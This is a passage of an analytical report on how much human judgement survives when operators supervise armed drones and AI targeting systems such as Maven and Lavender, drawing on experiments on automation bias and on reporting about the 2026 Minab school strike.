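A cheaper form of help is software that detects when an operator has missed something. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, in which computer-simulated operators controlled three drones. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze. If the student didn't look at an important change within three seconds, the software displayed a message, a colour change or a flashing box.

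The students scored better with the cues overall, but the improvement appeared only among those who had done the unaided trial first. Those who started with the cues did about as well in both trials, so practice may explain part of the gain. The cues didn't significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. Jei and colleagues used three drones in every trial, so their experiment can't show whether the cues would let one person supervise more.

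Such cues could shorten the time drones spend waiting for an operator. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone simulation, most of that waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. But an operator who looks at the right feed still has to decide whether the person in it is a lawful target.

Software can also take on more or less of the work as the operator's estimated workload changes. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated aircraft in which this improved performance. But if software for armed drones responds to overload by approving strikes, it takes over just when nobody has time to check it. It would be safer to send requests to a second operator or keep the munitions circling until the first operator catches up.

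The operator could also rush through a decision before the software detected the overload. The OFFSET estimates used 30 seconds of readings, while an operator with 20 munitions might have only about 21 seconds for each review under the 70 per cent rule. A count of waiting requests would be a faster trigger and wouldn't need a chest strap.

Explanations can also add to an operator's load. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of missions in which search drones explained their actions on screen. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The researchers then changed the display to give detailed explanations only when the software's confidence was low. This reduces clutter but helps little with mistakes the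 software makes with high confidence. In one of their scenarios, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

### Why the limits differ so much

The highest vehicle counts come from an online game by Becker and colleagues, in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots. Every robot received the same command, so a player with 500 robots still made one decision at a time. Players pushed an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots. In a related test, they did better when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. Such a display would not suit target discrimination, because an average would hide the one person in a group who had dropped a rifle.

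| Test | Vehicles or feeds per person | What the person decided | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force video experiments | 1 to 4 | Whether an object matched a known target | Targets found, false alarms |
| Experienced operators running missions | 2 worked well; most failed with 3 | What was happening in each place | Tracking time, missions completed |
| Olsen and Wood's robots | Levelled off at about 8 | Where each robot should go | Benefit of adding robots |
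| Tomahawk missiles | Up to 12 | Which missile should go to which target | Retargeting performance |
| Air Force munitions experiment | 4 to 16 | Which munition should attack which target | Targets hit, planning time |
| Experienced operators monitoring faults | About 15 | Whether a drone had a fault | Faults noticed, time taken |
| OFFSET field exercise | About 100 | Which group tactic to start | Workload, stress and fatigue |
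| Online swarm game | Up to 500 | Which way to push the whole swarm | Time to finish |

The number of vehicles increases down the table mainly because each vehicle needs fewer human decisions. Autonomy removes some decisions, such as how to fly around a building. Group commands remove others, but the operator still has to judge each person separately.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on how many errors the researchers or the army will accept. In the first Air Force experiment, a limit of two false alarms in eight trials would have allowed only one feed per person, because the average was already 2.2 with two feeds. A limit of five would have allowed four feeds, making the supervision ratio four times as high for the same people doing the same task.

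### From test results to a safe ratio

None of the results above measure attacks on protected people. The closest measures are the Air Force false alarms, which involved objects, and the mistaken destruction of friendly targets in the four-drone trials described earlier. Adams and colleagues used patterns to represent non-combatants, but measured only the commanders' workload, stress and fatigue.

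*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes a simulated mission in which an operator had to verify that a target was hostile and approve each weapon release. The main finding was that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show how often they approve the wrong target.

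An army can still use the lower limits as warnings. If experienced operators can't follow events through three cameras, it would be reckless to assume they can judge people through six without much better support. The higher limits don't justify giving one person that many vehicles, because the operators who reached them had easier decisions to make.

A test larger than most of these could measure the missing error rate. Suppose 25 operators each judge 12 different protected people while supervising six munitions, and none approves a wrongful attack. If errors are independent, those 300 correct judgements would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in such scenes is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 judgements without an error. The army would have to repeat the test for each ratio it wanted to use.

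## Can automatic target recognition make up for lost time?

Automatic target recognition can save an operator a lot of searching, because software can examine every feed at once, discard the empty scenes and send on only the likely targets. It helps much less with deciding whether each person it marks is a lawful target. The operator still has to make that judgement, and now does so after seeing that the software has marked the person as a likely target.

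### From searching to checking

The US Air Force experiment with parked vehicles gives an idea of how much software could reduce an operator's searching. Carretta and colleagues marked possible targets with magenta corners for some participants. The better of two sets of cues marked nine of the ten targets in each five-minute feed and two of the 240 other vehicles, or 44 of the 1,000 vehicles in four feeds. An operator who watched all four feeds at once and checked only the marked vehicles would have almost seven seconds for each, but would miss four of the 40 targets.

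The poorer set marked six of the ten targets and five other vehicles in each feed, which also makes 44 marks across four feeds. An operator who checked only the marked vehicles would be just as busy, and might not notice that the software was missing 16 targets instead of four.

In the experiment, participants found about 95 per cent of the targets and reported similar workloads with or without the cues. The targets were easy to spot, and participants had to scan every screen anyway to see the cues. With four feeds and the poorer cues, they found 90 per cent of the targets although the software had marked only 60 per cent, so they must have kept searching for themselves. Only six people used each version. Still, operators with such software can save much time only if they stop searching for themselves, and they will then miss any targets the software misses.

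Missing a tank is a military setback, but a bystander the software misses may be killed. Software built to find weapons may mark two people carrying long objects but not a child in the doorway behind them, and an operator who sees only a close-up of the marked people won't see the child.

Cues also help with only one of two kinds of visual mistake. *Errors in visual search* separates targets that people never look at from targets that they look at but fail to recognise. A cue can direct an operator's eyes to the man beside the burnt-out truck, but the operator may still mistake a wounded man for a fighter lying in ambush, and directing their eyes more accurately wouldn't prevent that.

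The strongest argument for cues may be that they help tired operators. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 US military personnel trained to find threats in sonar images of the sea floor. Over more than 24 hours without sleep, their accuracy with cues held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They worked without cues only while alert, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without cues when tired.

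If an army sets its software to mark every possible target, operators may end up ignoring the marks. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier simulated drone task in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when many were false.

### Approval or veto

Management by consent and management by exception differ most when the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, ten of them on protected people. As in the earlier example with a 30-second limit, an operator supervising eight munitions opens 66 of the requests before they expire and catches eight in ten of the mistakes among them.

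Under management by consent, about 1.3 of the wrongful strikes go ahead, along with up to 59 lawful ones. Under management by exception, unopened requests also go ahead, raising the totals to 4.7 wrongful strikes and up to 90 lawful ones. An army that counts only enemy losses will prefer management by exception.

Mitchell and colleagues tested management by exception in the four-aircraft simulation described earlier, with three participants at each of four levels of automation:

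- The lowest level gave participants a table of each aircraft's targets and deadlines.
- The second turned the table into a coloured timeline.
- The third added warnings of busy periods and suggested which deadlines to move.
- The highest level was management by exception, with a veto period of up to 30 seconds.

At the three lower levels, participants had to arm and fire every weapon themselves. No version proposed a strike and waited for approval, so the experiment does not directly compare management by exception with management by consent.

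Each participant ran two half-hour missions with 19 targets. One mission had seven events that forced a change of plan, and the other had 13. Management by exception had the best average score and the shortest total waits. In the busier mission, though, it reliably outscored only the third level, where participants tried so hard to rearrange the whole schedule that they neglected their aircraft.

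The detailed results only weakly support the claim in the report's summary that management by exception also led to more mistaken destruction of friendly targets. Participants made eight such errors in total. Management by exception produced more of them than the two middle levels, but fully manual control produced the most, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In each case, the participant or the aircraft struck a target that a message had already removed from the list, so none of the errors was a failure to recognise a target.

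Pace had a clearer effect than automation. Seven of the eight errors came in the busier mission, where each participant had about three chances to make an error, compared with two in the quieter mission. The error rate was therefore roughly 19 per cent in the busier mission and 4 per cent in the quieter one.

Vetoing also seemed to take attention. Participants under management by exception took about as long to answer side questions as those at the lowest level of automation, and longer than those at the two middle levels. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants had to work to keep track of what the aircraft were doing, yet also became complacent about the firing. An earlier study by Ruff and colleagues found that management by consent worked better than manual control or management by exception for supervising several drones. The experiments therefore don't show which arrangement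 performs best overall.

### When the software is wrong

An operator who reviews a request in time may still accept the software's mistake. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that people can favour its output even when other information contradicts it. An operator with this bias might approve a strike on a farmer because the software labelled a spade as a rifle, or overlook a child because the software gave no alert. Most experiments test only the first kind of error.

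In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people make decisions about simulated drone strikes with a robot adviser. Participants saw eight aerial images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which one it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

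When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people changed their answer 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They did this even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. They were somewhat less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

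These figures don't predict how often drone operators would defer to a machine, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't model military target identification. The task tested memory. Once the symbol had gone, participants couldn't check the image for the answer, so they had to trust either an uncertain memory or the robot. An operator whose target has just disappeared behind trees is in a similar position, but one with a clear live picture is not.

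People resist bad advice much better when they can check it. In the easier rounds of the West Point aircraft test, where participants could see enough of each aircraft to work out the answer, Kahn and colleagues estimate that wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public.

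The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the groups also differed in other ways. A much larger share of the cadets were men, and they took the test three years after the public did. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

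Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably too high because it includes every failure to switch answers as a rejection. The 516 cadet trials are about the number one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, and in many of those the cadets had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

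Expertise helps prevent automation bias, though not reliably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to be careful. But a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a large effect among radiologists reading mammograms. When the supposed AI gave a wrong rating, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the next ones.

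Telling people that the software makes mistakes may not help much either. In a classification experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants with no AI help made errors on 4 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong. Participants with AI help made errors on 35 per cent of these cases, or 32 per cent if they had received a warning.

People are less likely to check video when they have more feeds to check. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed people recordings of a mission with four search drones. When one drone reported an event, more than 80 per cent of lay viewers looked at its video to check, or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20 per cent looked at both videos. Even with a single report, five of the seven experts accepted a false claim that a drone had found a person. The expert group was tiny, but the drop in checking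 among lay viewers is a direct reason for concern about high supervision ratios.

More accurate software can make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong about ten proposals in 100 and a wary operator catches eight, so two get through. If an improved version is wrong about only two, but the operator trusts it too much to check, the same number get through.

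### The Patriot shootdowns

Two Patriot incidents in 2003 show what can happen when a crew has little time to question a machine's output. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

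Mitchell and colleagues note that crews often ran Patriot in highly automated modes, which made errors like these more likely. Crews failed to stop the attacks even though an aircraft is a much better-defined object than a surrendering soldier. But two incidents can't show how often crews accepted wrong classifications, or how often the system correctly identified a threat that crews would have missed.

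Over-reliance explains only part of what went wrong. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, not from the technology. Even a sceptical crew would struggle to use a system well with about 15 seconds, confusing displays and too little training. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is to blame for the resulting mistakes, not the individual operator's bias.

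### Could software discriminate better than people?

People also reject correct identifications made by software. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that human judgement always overrides the software would not have saved the passengers.

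Software doesn't get frightened or tired, and it can apply the same test to the sixth feed as to the first. For objects with a known shape, that may make it more accurate than a hurried person. An army can test this by giving the software and its operators the same unfamiliar images of tanks, with the same time limit, and comparing their mistakes. The result will depend on the software. In the luggage-screening experiment, people were more accurate without the aid, which was 85 per cent reliable. However, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* notes that in some earlier studies a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from time pressure.

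Militaries already use this kind of software. The American Maven Smart System, for example, uses computer vision to help identify targets. A single accuracy figure is of little use in judging such a system without separate rates for hits and false alarms, and a description of the test scenes. The scene matters because, as with human reviewers, a larger share of marks are wrong when targets are rare. In the Air Force experiment, ten of the 250 vehicles were targets, and two of 11 marks were wrong at the better rates that the researchers set. With only one target among the 250, about 70 per cent of marks would be wrong at the same rates.

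The case for software is much weaker when the question is whether the law protects someone. Developers train and test the software on examples with known answers. They can label a picture of a tank with near certainty, but to label a man in a field as a fighter, somebody has to know who he was and what he was doing. If a strike kills him, the army may never find out. If the army records him as a fighter because it attacked him, and developers train the next version on that record, they will teach the software to repeat any mistake.

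Soldiers may be more sceptical of software on moral questions than on visual ones. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, reports that participants often doubted the AI adviser's moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. But people don't always know how much advice has influenced them. Soldiers may also be less sceptical of a label such as "combatant", because it looks like a description of the picture even though it is partly a legal judgement.

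A safer use of the software would be to look for reasons not to strike, such as raised arms, a child-sized figure or a red cross. Suppose an operator reviews 100 requests, ten of which show protected people, and would wrongly approve two of those ten. If the software spots 70 per cent of protected people, its misses are unrelated to the operator's, and the operator heeds every warning, the average number of wrongful approvals falls to 0.6. If it also gives false warnings about 10 per cent of the lawful targets, the operator must review nine of them again. These false warnings take up time and may let some targets escape, but they don't cause a wrongful attack. The main danger is that operators would start to treat the absence of a warning as permission to strike.

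### What an operator needs in order to disagree

Software gives an operator time for judgement only if the operator can use that time to find its mistakes, which requires evidence other than the software's label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, but their participants had already given their own answer and still changed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. A drone operator also needs something to check the label against, such as the full video from before the software marked the target, a second sensor or a report from a nearby unit. A second program trained on the same pictures would be a poor substitute because it might make the same mistakes.

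The software's confidence scores also have to be calibrated, so that when it gives a score of 90 per cent, it is right nine times in ten. Operators could then spend longer on the doubtful cases. An army would need to check the scores in places like those where it plans to fight, since software that is well calibrated on a test range may give scores that are too high in a village. Even a reliable score covers only the classification the developers chose, so a score of 95 per cent that an object is a rifle does not tell the operator how likely it is that the man holding it is a lawful target.

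Under management by exception, the veto period must be long enough for the operator to reach each request. As in the earlier queue, the table is based on one request per munition every ten minutes and an average review time of 60 seconds. A request's timer stops when the operator opens it.

| Munitions | Veto period if at most 5% of requests go unreviewed | Veto period if at most 1% go unreviewed |
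|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 4 | 2.7 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 8 | 6.7 minutes | 14 minutes |

Armies choose management by exception to avoid waiting for the operator, and a 14-minute veto period would defeat that purpose. A short veto period is safe only when the operator has so little to do that management by consent would cause few delays anyway.

Finally, the operator needs enough time to disagree, which usually takes longer than agreeing. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to look at a marked target and accept the software's answer, but 60 seconds to investigate a doubt by replaying the video or calling another unit. If the operator has an average of *t* seconds per request, the share of requests they can investigate is

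(*t* − 10) / 50

up to a maximum of all of them. Under the 70 per cent rule, an operator with four munitions has 105 seconds per request and can investigate every one. With eight munitions, the operator has 52 seconds and can investigate 84 per cent. With 20 munitions and 21 seconds, the share falls to 22 per cent, and the operator has to accept the software's answer for the rest or let those requests expire. With 50 munitions, the operator has eight seconds, which is too short even to agree properly.

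## Do faster targeting interfaces leave more time for judgement?

A faster interface leaves more time to judge each target only if the army doesn't use the time saved to attack more targets. An operator with 50 munitions has eight seconds per request because too many requests reach one person. The headquarters staff who choose targets and pass them to weapon crews can run short of time in the same way. Software has sped up much of their work, and the United States used this software in a large air campaign against Iran in 2026.

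### What Maven speeds up

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and managing targets, and the data company Palantir builds most of it. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes analysts comparing printouts from terminals in different places.

In 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, merged 179 data sources and showed the results on one map. Maven uses computer vision to draw a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video, and a person can confirm or reject the label. When the user selects a target, the software compares the time to strike, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.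 According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Most of this saves clerical time, which staff spend finding files, copying coordinates and checking which aircraft has enough fuel. Judgement time is the time they spend working out whether the target is lawful and who might be near it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

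Clerical work and judgement overlap. Someone looking up the date of the latest satellite image, a seemingly clerical task, may discover that a barracks has become a school. An army that drops such steps to save time also loses some of the judgement they involve.

### Where the saved time goes

The average time for judging a target is whatever remains after the clerical work:

judgement time per target = staff time / number of targets − clerical time per target

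Suppose a targeting cell has 25 people who each work eight hours, or 12,000 staff-minutes a day. It handles 100 targets a day, and each needs 90 minutes of clerical work. That leaves 30 minutes (12,000/100 − 90) to judge each target. If new software cuts the clerical work to 10 minutes per target, the cell has 110 minutes to judge each one. But if the commander then asks for 600 targets a day, that time falls to 10 minutes.

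The break-even point is the number of targets at which judgement time returns to its original 30 minutes per target. With 10 minutes of clerical work, each target takes 40 minutes, so the cell can handle 300 targets in its 12,000 minutes.

| Clerical minutes per target | Targets a day | Judgement minutes per target | Judgement minutes a day, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
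| 10 | 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 30 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |

With 600 targets, the cell spends twice as much time on judgement as it did before the software arrived. A commander could truthfully tell an inquiry that staff now spend more time on judgement, although each target gets only a third as much of that time as before. At 1,200 targets, clerical work fills the day and leaves no time for judgement.

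The same arithmetic applies to one person supervising munitions. At 40 requests an hour, the operator has 90 seconds for each. If finding the right video and entering commands takes 30 seconds, 60 are left for judgement. An interface that cuts the 30 seconds to five would let the operator handle about 55 requests an hour and still have 60 seconds to judge each one. At 80 requests an hour, judgement time would fall to 40 seconds even with the faster interface.

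### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without reducing rigour or the quality of judgement.

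The published figures suggest that faster targeting interfaces do not leave more time for judgement. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, the staff time per target has fallen by 99 per cent. By Cukor's estimate, 3 per cent of the old time went on analysis, which for 2,000 people is the work of 60. Even if software does every clerical task, 20 people can give each target at most a third of the human analysis it used to get.

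This calculation is rough because Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general, many of the 2,000 may have had other duties, and software now does some of the analysis, such as counting vehicles. But a hundredth of the staff could give each target as much human judgement as before only if judgement had taken less than 1 per cent of the original staff's time.

A tenfold rise in targets with the same staff is easier to defend. Staff time per target falls to 10 per cent of the old level, so analysis can keep its 3 per cent if clerical work shrinks to 7 per cent. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery, claimed that language models add a fivefold gain in speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision. If an army used the full fiftyfold gain to produce more targets, each would get 2 per cent of the old staff time, and analysis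 would have to shrink even if clerical work fell to zero.

Speed also matters less if the machine's first answer is poor. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, a 2024 report for Bloomberg, Katrina Manson wrote that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven has improved since then, so the gap may have closed. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, and both are for identifying tanks rather than human targets.

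The two rates show why review time is valuable. An analyst who accepts every label without looking will be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 84 per cent. If the analyst looks independently and the errors are unrelated, the analyst and the label will both be wrong in only about 6 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.16). At least one will be right in the other 94 per cent, but when they disagree, someone needs time to find out which.

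An officer told Manson that they had signed off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Manson's figures don't separate clerical work from judgement. If clerical work fell from 90 seconds to 15, the officer still had 30 seconds to judge each target, but any smaller reduction left less time for judgement.

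### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

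At 1,000 strikes a day, there is one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers work in parallel, so the time available to review each target also depends on how many are on duty. With 100 on duty around the clock, each target could have had 144 minutes of one person's time, or about 14 minutes with ten.

Staff had also prepared many of the targets before the war. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish outlet Harici's account of a CNN investigation, describes analysts under intense pressure to update thousands of target records, some more than ten years old. Even normal planning for a day's air missions takes 72 hours, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

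For the same reason, reviewers may have been more hurried in the slower weeks. A list built up over years can supply 1,000 targets for the opening day. Later, staff must find, check and approve a larger share of targets during the fighting. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

Outsiders cannot work out the real review time because the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, their clerical load or the share of targets prepared in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the time operators have to review target packages is "exceedingly small". He may well be right, but this is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

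### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name used in Gaza. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the person was a man, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

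The officers said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of the people it marked. Some shared a name with a militant or had acquired a phone that once belonged to one. Checking that the target is male would miss most of these mistakes, because the people marked in error would mostly be men too. If the 10 per cent rate held for all 37,000, the system marked about 3,700 people wrongly.

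The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack. The military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule can require an independent examination while an officer in a hurry spends 20 seconds on it. The officers were anonymous and few, so their accounts can't establish how long a typical review took. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing review times from its computer logs, but it gave no figure in its reply.

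Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each it takes 18,500 hours, or about 46 days for 50 analysts working eight hours a day. An army of Israel's size could have found 50 analysts, but it would have had to wait weeks for them to finish. Abraham's sources described pressure from their superiors to "bring us more targets".

### Why a school was on the strike list

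On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that nobody has made a final count.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target, according to Just Security, although satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The school had also gained playgrounds and bright paint. Amnesty found that guided weapons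 hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which suggests that planners mistook the school for part of the base.

Old data therefore put the school on the list, and the error predated the rush to war by years. A letter on Senator Tim Kaine's website cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, but that officials kept revalidating the school as a target.

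Nobody caught the error in time because the work was rushed. Before the war, analysts updated the records of moving targets and immediate threats first and left many fixed sites for later. Alerts in the target database warned that some records were years out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", and cites anonymous sources who said that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school.

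Other weaknesses made a mistake more likely. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database, so the information never reached the commanders. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also cut by 90 per cent the teams that help check targets and compile lists of places not to strike. Harici reports that Central Command had gone from ten specialists in preventing civilian casualties to one.

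The evidence that AI caused the strike is much weaker. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that investigators considered whether AI models or other data software were to blame, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Some press reports cite over-reliance on AI, and Klare calls AI's role unclear. The published evidence includes no record of what Maven displayed for this target or how long anyone looked at it, so it can't show whether automation bias played a part.

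In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or a side effect of the attack on the base. This fits the old-data explanation, because people can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and the American conduct reckless. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

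The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted an initial report in April, but Central Command held on to it. One US official told Cohen that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

Checking a recent photograph might have saved the children, since a satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the schoolyard. More time with the stored record would not have helped, because the record described a military site. If comparing one record with a recent image takes an hour (an invented figure), 125 people could check 1,000 targets in one working day. The base was a fixed site and Washington chose the date of the attack, so it could have delayed at least this strike until the check was done.

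Faster software could have helped here too. If Maven or the target database had been linked to the separate tool, the analyst's note about the site could have appeared next to the target. The old, disconnected systems were part of the problem, and Maven is best at merging sources.

### Harder cases or more targets?

Defenders of fast interfaces argue that the time saved lets people concentrate on difficult targets. CSET argues that decision-support software can make military planning quicker and less labour-intensive while preserving the quality of human judgement. However, its two case studies, on ammunition supply and air mission planning, are projections of what software could do and don't measure errors in choosing targets.

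The argument can hold even when the number of targets rises. With 600 targets, the cell in the earlier example has 6,000 minutes a day for judgement. If it gives an hour to each of the hardest 60, the other 540 get about four and a half minutes each. That may be plenty for a missile launcher alone in a desert. With 300 targets, the cell could give an hour to each of the hardest 30 and still have almost 27 minutes for each of the rest.

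Someone must be able to tell the hard cases from the easy ones, though. On paper, the school at Minab was an easy case, a fixed building on a known base. Analysts gave its record a low priority because the site was fixed. A system that allocated review time by how certain each record looked would have given the school very little.

Some evidence also supports the charge that speed raises quotas. Officials present the number of targets struck as an achievement, and Abraham's sources describe direct pressure for more. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with military success. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the pace of American strikes, since the government might have wanted 1,000 on the first day with any software. But CSIS estimates that the old methods would have allowed only about a tenth as many.

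Commanders sometimes have good reason to use the time saved on more targets. If Iranian crews are about to launch missiles at a city, striking ten launchers after a short check may save more lives than striking two after a long one. That reason applies much less to barracks and offices that will still be there next week. To get the benefit of speed without losing judgement, a commander could reserve short checks for targets that can't wait.

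### Pauses and required reasons

Designers can build delay into an interface, most simply with a timer that disables the approve button for, say, 20 seconds. This prevents reflex approvals, but it can't make anyone look at the picture. It would not have slowed the officer who spent 20 seconds on each suspect Lavender flagged.

A timer that forces a pause also makes requests wait longer. In the earlier queue, requests waited an average of 40 seconds when an operator had four munitions and each review took 60 seconds. Adding a 20-second pause to every review raises the average wait to 91 seconds. With eight munitions, the operator can no longer keep up. A pause therefore needs to come with a tighter cap on requests, or the operator will work from older images and miss more deadlines.

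Experiments outside the military give some support to making people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide for themselves first. People who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least. The task involved the ingredients of meals, and soldiers under fire would have stronger reasons to remove a feature that slows them down.

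The Minab school strike illustrates the risk of relying on prompts alone. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes repeated alerts in the Pentagon's system to re-verify old intelligence, and Harici reports that a target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. The people who could override the alerts were also under pressure to produce targets quickly.

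A stricter design would keep a fixed site off the target list until somebody attached a recent image. If commanders wanted an exception, an officer who wasn't responsible for the number of strikes could decide whether to allow it. The rule would rarely delay an urgent attack on a moving launcher, because the crew attacking it would normally have a live picture.

Requiring officers to give reasons works best when they must enter a fact. A box labelled "justification" soon fills up with phrases such as "valid military target", which an officer can paste 600 times a day. A form that requires the date of the latest image, and what it shows around the building, is harder to complete without looking at the image, and it leaves a record that investigators can check. If the form takes two minutes per target, 600 targets use 1,200 staff-minutes, a tenth of the cell's day. That is reasonable if the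 form replaces less useful paperwork, but otherwise it would cut judgement time from ten minutes per target to eight.

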